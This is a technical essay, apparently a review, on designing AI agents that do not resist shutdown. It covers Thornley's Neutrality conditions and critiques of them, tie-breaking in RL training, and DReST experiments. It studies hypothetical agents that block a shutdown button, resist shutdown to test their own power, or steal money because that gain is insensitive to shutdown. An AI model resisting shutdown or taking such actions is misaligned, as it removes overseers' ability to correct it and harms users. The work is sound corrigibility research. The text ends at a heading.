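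### When Neutrality does not protect the button

An agent that maximises expected value blocks the shutdown button when the gain from continuing instead of shutting down outweighs what it loses by blocking. A neutral agent doesn't take the size of that gain into account. If, comparing runs of the same length, blocking leaves it worse off at some length and better off at none, it doesn't block, even if staying on would gain it a billion coins.

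The cost of resisting shutdown still has to be positive. If the agent can use the button's parts to make more paperclips at every length, Neutrality requires it to take the button apart. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, because resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. He also assumes that an agent never chooses an option that it disprefers to another available option. Given this assumption, the agent never resists shutdown when every way of resisting is costly in this sense.

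A drawback of resisting shutdown matters only if the agent believes in it. Thornley thinks developers can be fairly sure that an agent will have some of these beliefs, such as that resisting uses resources, because it needs them to do well in training.

Thornley's own exceptions include an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent has no resources it could have used better, so it gives up nothing by resisting. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

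A harder exception arises when the agent would learn something about its own abilities by surviving an attempt to block. Suppose it would conclude from surviving that it is powerful and expect to make 10 paperclips. Leave then gives 1 paperclip at the shorter length and 3 at the longer, while Block gives 0 and 10. Each option is better at one length, so Neutrality doesn't rule out Block.

Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles most such cases. A useful agent needs a stronger condition anyway, because Neutrality doesn't settle ordinary investment choices either. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or instead add $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds together an option's value under early shutdown and its value under late shutdown,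 without weighting them by how likely the option makes each shutdown time. If a dollar counts the same in both cases, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It acts as if it were certain that its actions can't change the probability of shutdown.

In the case about power, though, the same sum gives Leave 1 + 3 = 4 and Block 0 + 10 = 10, so with equal weights, the stronger condition makes the agent block.

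Thornley's best reply is that the agent would barely try to block shutdown. Surviving after a feeble attempt is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, and a feeble attempt uses fewer resources. In his example, the agent would put in so little effort that its chance of late shutdown rose from 10% to only 10.01%. He adds that surviving without blocking would also be good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. The first reply depends on the agent drawing the right conclusion from a small effort, which seems plausible but is not part of POST or Neutrality.

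### Whether gaps would last

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps have a reason to close them. The agents in their model accept a trade only if they prefer the new option to the one they hold. Suppose such an agent holds *s* and will be offered a swap for *l*, then, if it accepts, a swap of *l* for *s+*. It has no preference for *l* over *s*, so it refuses the first swap and never gets *s+*. It would have done better by committing in advance to both swaps. But an agent that always makes these swaps acts as if it ranked *s+* above *l* and *l* above *s*, which leaves no gap.

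Such a commitment could also change how often the agent ends up with *l*, and the agent has no preference about that change. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by having the agent commit to accepting each swap with some probability. The agent chooses the two probabilities so that its overall chance of ending up with *l* stays the same. The commitment then only moves probability from *s* to *s+*, which the agent prefers to *s*.

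Thornley blames the agent's rule for deciding which trades to accept. An agent can instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any that ends in a worse outcome than another available sequence. This rules out keeping *s*, because two swaps lead to *s+*, which the agent prefers. The agent may still stop at *l* or go on to *s+*, so it keeps its preference gap. An agent that didn't foresee the second offer would miss *s+*, but it wouldn't know this and so would have no reason to change its preferences.

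Wentworth objected that real agents may not know which trades they will be offered, even if they can look ahead. Thornley replies by treating the first swap as a lottery over what the agent might end up with. If the agent prefers this lottery to *s*, it makes the swap. If it doesn't, keeping *s* is no mistake by its own standards.

This seems to me a good answer to the claim that the agent must close its own gaps. It is a weaker answer to the claim that training closes them, since training over many trades can favour a short-sighted agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this may be hard to avoid. In the same exchange, he also conceded that an agent with gaps might not object to losing them, because if it came to prefer *l* to *s*, it would never make a choice that was worse by its old preferences.

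Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position with proofs. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that agents with preference gaps avoid sure losses and don't pass up sure gains if they follow this rule, even under uncertainty. For agents that pick the best plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this restriction for agents that reason backwards from the end.

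To avoid losses in this way, an agent that has given up *s+* for *l* must then refuse to swap *l* for *s*, as in Mandler's sequence of trades. An observer who saw it reliably keep *l* might conclude that it prefers to carry on. After many such choices, the agent might behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the *trammelling* concern.

When the agent knows what choices may lie ahead, Petersen thinks the concern is confused. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will go, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. The agent likewise chose one plan from several acceptable ones, and the later refusal was part of that plan.

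The mule's case does not cover options that the agent had never thought of. For these, Petersen proves limits on how far the agent's behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences. The resemblance grows only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options that are all unranked against each other sets an upper limit on it, and some sets of options always keep their gaps. The proofs leave out chance events, which he postpones to later work. They also don't guarantee that the gaps a designer needs, those between short and long trajectories, will survive.

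Thornley relies on *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets an agent's past affect what it prefers now. He replies that designers need only care whether an agent can do it, and it plainly can. He also points out that his agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where they choose only between same-length lotteries. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks all of these, so the trades that exploit gaps would not arise. The gaps still affect deployment because they shape, during training, how the agent ranks these lotteries.

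### Recklessness about early shutdown

An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown leaves the button alone, but it also doesn't avoid giving people a reason to press it. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can either work or steal. Stealing brings in a dollar more immediately, but people will probably find out and shut the agent down. If the agent keeps running, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole.

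| Action | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.99 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.01 | $3 |

Stealing pays a dollar more at each length, so a neutral agent steals, giving up $97 of expected value to gain a dollar. The case has the same form as Leave and Block. In both, the agent chooses the action that is better at each length over the one that makes late shutdown more likely. We want that result when the alternative is blocking a shutdown button but not when it is honest work, and Neutrality leads to the same choice in both cases.

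In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. He objects that POST measures an agent's usefulness relative to trajectory length and ignores the value of longer trajectories, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. In the bank example, if the later earnings are M dollars instead of 100, working has an expected total of 1 + 0.99M dollars and stealing has 2 + 0.01M. The neutral agent still steals, which lowers its expected total by 0.98M − 1 dollars, or $979,999 when M is a million. A similar loss could occur legally if the agent skipped a dollar's worth of maintenance that would have kept it running for years.

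Thornley accepts that recklessness is a drawback of his proposal. He points out that every approach short of full alignment will produce some choices that people dislike, and that a neutral agent will let people shut it down after it makes such a choice, so developers can retrain it. If they lower the immediate value of stealing from 2 to 0, working becomes better than stealing at each trajectory length, and the agent works. On this view, developers have to get POST right the first time, but they can correct everything else by trial and error.

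The correction can also be small, because a neutral agent compares actions one length at a time. A penalty of a little over a dollar is enough to stop the theft, whether M is a hundred or a billion. But developers have to find and penalise each reckless act separately, and some of these acts may do serious damage before anyone shuts the agent down. An agent that cared about its later earnings would avoid all of them without separate penalties.

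A neutral agent can still try to avoid some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car does not count as shut down. Two trajectories in which the signal never arrives count as having the same length, even if the robot is wrecked early in one of them. The robot can therefore prefer to look before crossing the road.

Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without POST. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for catastrophic resistance, so he sees less reason to accept the loss. Thornley sees POST as a backup in case other safeguards fail, and he considers an agent that sometimes gets itself shut down much less dangerous than one that nobody can shut down.

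## What learning algorithms do when two outcomes pay the same

A designer has to produce indifference or a preference gap through training, but when both trajectories earn the same reward, the reward does not determine which one training will produce. Every probability p of choosing the long trajectory *l* over the short trajectory *s* is optimal, so the trained policy's p depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms keep the choice random, while others turn chance events early in training into a consistent choice of one trajectory.

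### Ties that discounting breaks

Two outcomes are tied only if their returns are equal after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 10 steps adds about 0.90 to the return, and the same reward after 60 steps adds about 0.55. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to take the earlier one, although a log of undiscounted scores would show 1 for both. To create a tie, the designer has to raise the later reward to about 1.65.

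This correction works for only one discount factor. If someone later trains the agent with a factor of 0.95, the early reward adds about 0.60 and the enlarged late reward adds only about 0.08. Thornley and colleagues used 0.95 in their gridworlds, so the maximum they divide each coin's value by is a discounted total.

### Policy gradients with two actions

Suppose now that the tie is exact and both trajectories return 1. We can describe the policy by a single number θ, the log-odds of *l*, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs the policy and then adjusts θ according to the return R, a learning rate α and a *baseline* b that the trainer subtracts from the return:

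- after *l*, θ rises by α(R − b)(1 − p)
- after *s*, θ falls by α(R − b)p

Without a baseline (b = 0), each choice makes the agent more likely to repeat it. If α is 0.1 and p starts at 0.5, choosing *l* once raises p to about 0.512, and choosing *s* lowers it to about 0.488. The change in θ averages p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0, but its variance is α²p(1 − p), which is positive, so θ follows a random walk.

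The steps of this walk become smaller on average near the extremes. At p = 0.5, θ typically takes about 400 episodes to move by 1, which is enough to carry p to 0.73 or 0.27. At p = 0.999, the same movement takes about 100,000 episodes. The policy therefore spends most of a long run close to one action, although the reward favours neither. It can still return, because if the agent kept choosing *l*, the chance of *s* would fall only in proportion to 1/n after n episodes. These chances sum to infinity, so the agent eventually chooses *s* again. But training runs are finite and often use a falling learning rate, so a run may end with the policy near an extreme.

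The *natural* policy gradient divides each of these steps by p(1 − p). Without a baseline, choosing *l* then raises θ by α/p, which is at least α however often the agent has already chosen *l*. The chance of *s* falls exponentially as the agent repeats *l*, and the agent may never choose *s* again. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that this can happen even when the repeated action is the worse one. They gave two actions rewards of 1 and 0, used a baseline of −1, and did 100 runs at each of three learning rates. From the lowest rate to the highest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the action with reward 0. When the two rewards are equal and the baseline is below them, the same reasoning applies to both actions, and the policy will eventually settle on one of them.

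*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency by a "committal rate", which is how fast the probability of all other actions vanishes if the agent keeps sampling one action. Some standard convergence results don't cover equal rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and so does *Small steps no more* (2025), which extends the analysis to any constant learning rate.

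The result depends on the baseline b, which is subtracted from the reward R in each update. When both outcomes give a reward of 1 and b = 1, every update is zero and the policy keeps its starting probabilities, whether those are 50/50 or 90/10. Trainers often use a learned estimate of the policy's average return as the baseline. With equal rewards, this average is 1 whatever the policy's probabilities are, so the probabilities drift early in training and stop once the estimate is accurate. If the baseline is above the reward, each update makes the chosen outcome less likely, and Chung and colleagues found that policies with higher baselines stay random for longer.

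A perfect baseline keeps the policy from changing only if the rewards have no noise. Suppose *l* gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its average reward still equals that of *s*, but with a baseline of 1, every long run produces a positive or negative update. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models learning as a mixture of drift and diffusion, and finds that the diffusion spreads policies in proportion to the variance of the rewards.

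### Group-normalised methods

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of answers, scores them and computes an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The model then becomes more likely to give answers with positive advantages and less likely to give those with negative ones. If every answer scores 1, every advantage is 0 and the scores don't change the model. An agent that produced only *s* and *l*, and received equal reward for both, would keep its starting probabilities.

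Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the method very sensitive to small differences in return. If half of a group scores 1 and the other half 1.1, the advantages are about −1 and +1. If the better half scores 1.01 instead, the advantages are almost the same, as long as the difference is much larger than the tiny constant in the denominator. A 1% error in equalising returns therefore trains the agent about as strongly as a 10% error.

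Failures can push the policy away from an even split between *s* and *l* even when both earn the same reward. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, four long trajectories and two short ones collect their coin, and the other two runs collect nothing. The mean score is 0.75, and each success has an advantage of about 0.58. Training adds four times this advantage to the log-odds of *l* and twice this advantage to those of *s*, both measured against a fixed alternative that didn't occur in the group. So *l* becomes more likely relative to *s*, although both earned a reward of 1, and it is then more likely to outnumber *s* in the next group too.

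Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested what happens when several outputs earn the same reward, using a small policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, one came to dominate in each of five runs. The same output dominated in three runs, and each of the others in one. When one output started with 41% of the probability on correct outputs, and the others with 32% and 27%, it dominated every time. An output that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the groups sampled for training, so nothing reinforces it. In groups of eight, an output with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in a hundred.

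Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar effect without any sampling noise, for a policy that follows the exact gradient of expected return. If successes pay 1, failures pay 0 and the current chance of failure is f, their equation makes the log-odds of *l* over *s* grow at the rate

f × (probability of *l* − probability of *s*).

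They call the resulting collapse inevitable. That is too strong for our two trajectories, because the rate of drift is zero if the agent can't fail or if *s* and *l* are exactly equally likely. They reply that random initialisation or sampling noise would immediately break the symmetry in the second case. The first case limits the result more, because the drift is fastest while the agent still makes many mistakes and slows as they become rare.

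Language models show the same pattern when several answers are correct and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers. A model trained with a variant of GRPO became more accurate on this problem, but its correct answers converged on one. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports less diversity among correct answers after GRPO on all six of its maths benchmarks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute such losses to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. These updates add little to what it can solve but still concentrate probability on the answers it samples most.

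### Value-based methods

Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the return of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose both actions return 1, both estimates start at 0, and each update moves the estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way to the observed return. If the agent tries *l* first, its estimate for *l* rises to 0.1 while its estimate for *s* stays at 0, so it will keep taking *l* unless something makes it explore.

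If both estimates start at 2 instead, the first update lowers the estimate for *l* to 1.9 and the agent switches to *s*. It then alternates between the two according to a fixed rule, although its choices look varied. If the estimates become exactly equal, the tie-breaking rule determines the choice. With noisy rewards, the higher estimate can keep changing, and the agent's preferred option changes with it.

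Trainers usually add exploration by making the agent act at random in, say, 10% of choices. An agent whose estimates favour *l* will then take *s* in 5% of all choices. This rate isn't evidence of how the agent values *s*, because it would be the same if the reward for *l* were a hundred times as large.

### Adding an entropy bonus

A designer who wants random choice can reward it directly. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are, and an *entropy bonus* of strength a changes the quantity that training maximises to

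expected return + a × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

When the two outcomes give equal reward, the expected return is the same for every p, so the bonus alone determines the optimum, which is unique at p = ½.

Suppose *s* improves by d to become *s+*, and let q be the probability of choosing it. The objective is highest where d + a ln((1 − q)/q) = 0, which gives

q = 1/(1 + exp(−d/a)).

With d = 0.1 and a = 1, the agent chooses *s+* about 52.5% of the time. Lowering a to 0.01 raises this to about 99.995%, so the agent takes *l* about once in 22,000 choices. The table shows the chance of choosing the improved option for a wider range of values.

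| Improvement | a = 1 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.995% | almost 100% |

Only the ratio d/a matters, so multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the bonus by 10. In the false tie from discounting, where the returns are about 0.90 and 0.55, an agent with a = 0.1 would take the earlier reward about 97% of the time.

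The bonus also makes the agent worse at its job, because it rewards choosing randomly between good and bad actions too. With a = 1, an agent that can collect an extra coin worth 0.1 without giving anything up will leave it behind 47.5% of the time. Thornley and colleagues considered a similar idea, turning a value-based method's estimates into probabilities, which gives the same formula with the usual softmax function. They rejected it because the agent would always have some chance of choosing each inferior action.

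Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that if the bonus is small enough, the best policy never gives a wrong answer and chooses evenly among the right ones. They are correct about the even choice, but their formula still gives wrong answers some probability. If a wrong answer earns 1 less reward than a right one and a = 0.1, the best policy gives that wrong answer about once for every 22,000 times it gives a particular right one. In their simulation, stronger bonuses put more probability on wrong outputs.

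Reaching the optimum may also take a long time. The bonus changes θ in proportion to p(1 − p), which is small near the extremes. With a = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that starts at p = 0.99 would need about 30,000 updates to fall to 0.73, ignoring noise.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for departing from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that rewards choices that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model is 50/50 between *s* and *l*, the extra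 term is constant, which leaves only the effect of the entropy bonus.

For other reference models, the optimal policy satisfies

odds of *l* over *s* = reference odds × exp((R(*l*) − R(*s*))/β).

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds stay the same as in the reference model. A model that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of *l* stays at 99 to 1, however strong the penalty is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out this consequence in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and confirm it in a small simulation, in which training never came to favour the less likely of two equally rewarded answers.

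If the returns differ, a weak penalty does little to stop the model from strongly favoring the better answer. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a return difference of 0.1 between two initially equally likely answers makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because no answer's probability falls to zero. The two papers differ on what counts as collapse, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ is zero for practical purposes.

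*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the "effective number" of distinct solutions, which is the exponential of the entropy. By this measure, a 50/50 policy has 2 effective options, and a 99-to-1 policy has about 1.06.

The designer has to adjust the equal rewards to get a 50/50 choice from a model that starts at 99 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by β times the difference in log-probability. With β = 0.1, *s* would need an extra reward of about 0.46 to become as likely as *l*. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. The policy then settles on choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. That gives 50/50 when the rewards are equal, and about 52% for *s+* if its reward rises from 1 to 1.1.

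*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, proposes a separate baseline for each action, so that a given reward changes the policy by a fixed amount and no more. In the simplest setting, this gives the same odds as a reference penalty with β = 1 and the initial policy as the reference. A small network trained this way on a repeated prisoner's dilemma kept mixing its choices, but results were inconsistent across trials.

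### Random choice, fixed habits and gaps

The next table compares the methods at an exact tie, and then after enough further training with *s+* in place of *s*.

| Method | *s* against *l* | *s+* against *l* |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | Wanders, mostly near one action | *s+* |
| Baseline equal to the reward | Keeps its starting probabilities | *s+* |
| Natural gradient, low baseline | Locks on to one action | *s+*, or stuck on *l* |
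| GRPO, no failures | Keeps its starting probabilities | *s+* |
| GRPO, some failures | Drifts towards whichever is ahead | *s+*, unless it has become too rare to sample |
| Value-based, with exploration | Higher estimate, or the tie-breaking rule | *s+*, apart from exploration |
| Entropy bonus | 50/50 | *s+* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/a)) |
| Reference penalty | Reference odds | Reference odds, shifted towards *s+* by a factor exp(d/β) |

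An agent with a preference gap must vary its choice, so a fixed habit of choosing *l* is not a gap. Such a habit can survive an improvement to *s*, but only because the agent rarely or never tries the improved version, *s+*. Under REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 and an improvement of 0.1, an agent that starts out choosing *l* with probability 0.999 takes roughly 100,000 episodes to reach 50/50, ignoring noise. For most of that time it reliably chooses *l*, so by the behavioural definition it prefers *l*.

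Random choice between *s* and *l* is not enough to show a preference gap either. Without a regulariser, an agent that starts out choosing them equally often learns to take *s+* over *l* every time, as an indifferent agent would. With an entropy bonus of a = 1 and an improvement of 0.1, the agent still takes *l* over *s+* 47.5% of the time, but it also takes *s* over *s+* 47.5% of the time. It therefore fails the second step of the sweetening test, which requires a reliable preference for *s+* over *s*, even though its continued choice of *l* may look like a gap. With a smaller bonus, it passes that step, but the improvement that makes it reliably prefer *s+* to *s* also makes it prefer *s+* to *l*.

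A skewed reference model can produce a more convincing imitation of a preference gap. Suppose the reference model favours *l* over *s* by 10 to 1 but is even between *s* and *s+*, that β = 0.1, and that a tester counts a preference as reliable if the agent chooses one option at least 99% of the time. When *s* and *l* have equal reward, the agent chooses *s* about 9% of the time. If *s+* has a reward 0.5 higher, the agent chooses it over *s* 99.3% of the time but over *l* only 93.7% of the time. The tester would record a preference for *s+* over *s* but none between *l* and either of them, which is the pattern a preference gap would produce.

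The agent has one hidden score for each trajectory, equal to the trajectory's return plus β times its log-probability under the reference model. It chooses reliably only when the scores differ by enough. This is the same kind of threshold as in Luce's semiorders, so a second improvement reveals it. If *s++* adds another 0.5 to the return, the agent chooses it over *l* 99.95% of the time.

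## What experiments show about ties and gaps in trained policies

A tester who turns each choice probability into a yes-or-no verdict can mistake an agent with a skewed reference model for one with a preference gap. Keeping the probabilities makes this mistake less likely, and it suits trained policies, whose choices are often partly random.

### The sweetening test for a random policy

The tester can plot how often the agent chooses the improved short trajectory *s+* over the original *s* as the improvement grows, and how often it chooses *s+* over the long trajectory *l*. The first curve gives the scale for interpreting the second. An improvement is large if it strongly changes the agent's choices between the two short trajectories, regardless of how many coins it is worth.

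The curves are easiest to compare in log-odds. Suppose an agent gives each trajectory one score, and each 0.1 difference in score adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the higher-scoring trajectory, as with an entropy bonus of 0.1. The table shows the chance of choosing *s+*. The last two columns are for an agent whose reference model favours *l* by 10 to 1 and an agent with a preference gap.

| Improvement to *s* | *s+* over *s*, all agents | *s+* over *l*, one score, starting at a tie | *s+* over *l*, one score, leaning to *l* | *s+* over *l*, preference gap |
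|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 21.4% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 50% |

The curve for the agent that leans to *l* starts lower than the curve for the agent at a tie, but its log-odds also rise by 1 for each 0.1. For the agent with a gap, the log-odds against *l* do not change. Dividing the slope of the second curve by the slope of the first therefore gives 1 for an agent with one score per trajectory and 0 for an agent with a gap that covers every improvement tested. A limited gap gives a curve that is flat at first and then climbs. A ratio of 0.3 would be hard to interpret, because the agent might simply find unlike trajectories harder to compare.

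Preferences for very small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose an agent with one score per trajectory takes the better option 51.25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this rate from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 12,500 choices. The test would need about 780 choices if the rate were 55%, and about 190 if it were 60%. With only 500 choices, a tester would detect the 51.25% agent's preference less than a tenth of the time, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence of a gap.

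The tester needs far fewer choices when the improvement is larger. If the agent takes *s+* over *s* 99% of the time, an agent with one score that started at a tie will also take *s+* over *l* 99% of the time, while an agent with a wide gap may still take it only half the time. If the tester offers ten choices and counts nine or ten choices of *s+* as a preference, the result will be wrong about 1% of the time for the 50% agent and less often for the 99% agent. But an improvement this large could exceed a narrow gap and leave it undetected, so the tester also needs to try improvements of other sizes, all along the curve.

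### How DReST rewards variety

The main experiments on shutdown and preference gaps use DReST, a reward designed to make agents vary their trajectory length. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment. In round i, a coin of value c pays

0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total it could have collected at the length it chose. The penalty factor of 0.9 is a setting that the trainer can change. Each earlier choice of the same length cuts the payment by 10%, and the term (i − 1)/k compensates an agent that spreads its choices evenly.

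Suppose there are two lengths and two rounds, and the agent always collects the best coins for its chosen length. The reward is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for repeating the length and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, for switching. A policy that always chooses the same length gets a total of about 1.95, while one that chooses between them with equal probability gets about 2.00 on average. The difference grows quickly with more rounds. Over 32 rounds, the fixed policy gets about 15.9 and the random policy about 32.7.

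An agent that remembered its last choice could do better than either by reliably alternating between the lengths, which would earn it 2.05 with certainty. To prevent this, the trainers make the rounds look identical and give the agent no memory of earlier ones. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

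DReST still gives equal reward to the best short and long trajectories in every menu, because it divides by m. The penalty then makes choosing the two equally often the only optimal mixture. Without it, any mixture would be optimal.

### Simple agents in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues published their first tests of DReST in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. Their agents used a tabular form of REINFORCE, which uses a table of situations instead of a neural network. In the main grid, the best short trajectory collected a coin worth 2 and the best long one collected a coin worth 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was the value of the coins, discounted over time.

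Two scores summarise the results. *Neutrality* is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice between lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. *Usefulness* is the fraction of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collects. The default agents averaged 0.199 for neutrality, which is about the entropy of a 97–3 split, and the DReST agents averaged 0.9945. Usefulness was similar, at 0.936 for the default agents and 0.900 for the DReST agents.

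This is good evidence that DReST makes simple agents vary their choices. It is little evidence of whether they have preference gaps, because neutrality measures behaviour in one menu at a time. An agent with an entropy bonus and a plain tie would also score 1 on neutrality.

Combining results from several grids comes closer to a sweetening test. In one grid, the DReST agents varied between a short trajectory and a long one, each with a coin worth 1. In another, they reliably chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but still varied between the better long trajectory and a short one with a coin worth 1. An agent that showed all three patterns would have a gap by Thornley's behavioural definition. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent showed all three. They expected that one agent trained on all the grids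 would behave the same way.

They also tested what happens when the trainer cannot equalise the returns. In a further grid, they left out the division by m and turned off discounting over time. One coin was always worth 1, and the other was worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose the less common length at least about 11% of the time.

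The length of the series helps explain this tolerance. If one coin is worth ten times as much as the other, an agent that has taken the larger coin 22 times in a row would get more from the smaller one in the next round, because 0.9^22 is just under a tenth. These agents played 64 rounds in each series. With only two rounds, an advantage of about 12% would make a fixed choice optimal. The experiment therefore measures how much inequality the penalty can overcome. It does not show how an agent responds when one of its options improves, because each coin value had a separate group of ten agents.

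### Neural networks in unfamiliar grids

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained each agent, a neural network, on 976 grids and tested it on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. Each agent learned by one of two standard methods, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) or Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), over 100 million steps. The test scores are averages over five training runs.

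| Agents | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents learned to vary which trajectory length they chose, and they kept doing so on grids they had never seen. On those new grids, they also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than the default agents did, although the default agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helps to prevent overfitting.

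An agent with an average neutrality of 0.75 might choose one length about 79% of the time in every grid. Or it might choose evenly in three quarters of the grids and have a preference in the rest, where it always takes the same length. The average does not show which length the agent favours.

Their usefulness scores also weaken the case for gaps. The sweetening test requires an agent to respond reliably to improvements between trajectories of the same length, and these agents missed about a quarter of the available coin value. In some grids, an agent may have varied its trajectory length because it had not learned where the better coins were.

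Usefulness also doesn't measure what an agent loses by choosing a less productive length, as Thornley and his co-authors acknowledge. In Cullen and colleagues' example grid, the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one a coin worth 4. An agent that always chooses the long one collects 4, and an agent that chooses evenly averages 3, yet both can score 1 for usefulness. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such a loss can be arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths always collects at least half of the best expected total.

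### Language models and the choice of length

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced the original language-model experiments with a larger set. The team trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday assignments. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for a short run, and a better and a worse result for a long one. In a sample prompt about writing a policy memo, the short options scored 7 and 6, and the long options scored 10 and 8.

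The test used 500 prompts about kinds of task that had not appeared in training. The team read the model's probability for each option directly, which avoided sampling error and the need to collect 12,500 answers.

| Model | Chance of a long option | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.995 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.487 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama before training | 0.789 | 0.709 | 0.944 |
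| Llama after DReST | 0.502 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With a neutrality score of 0.998, the model must have been about equally likely to choose either option on nearly every prompt. The average of 0.487 doesn't show this by itself, because a model that always chose the long option on 49% of prompts and never on the others would have about the same average. That model's neutrality score would be 0.

These results fit a preference gap much better than the grid results. In a prompt like the one about the memo, the trained models almost never chose a long option worth two points less than the best long one, or a short option worth one point less than the best short one. Yet they chose about evenly between a long option worth 10 and a short one worth 7. To do this, an agent that gave each option a single score based on its points would have to add a bonus of exactly three points to the short options.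 The same bonus would not produce an even split in any prompt where the best long and short options differed by some other amount.

### Paying to influence shutdown

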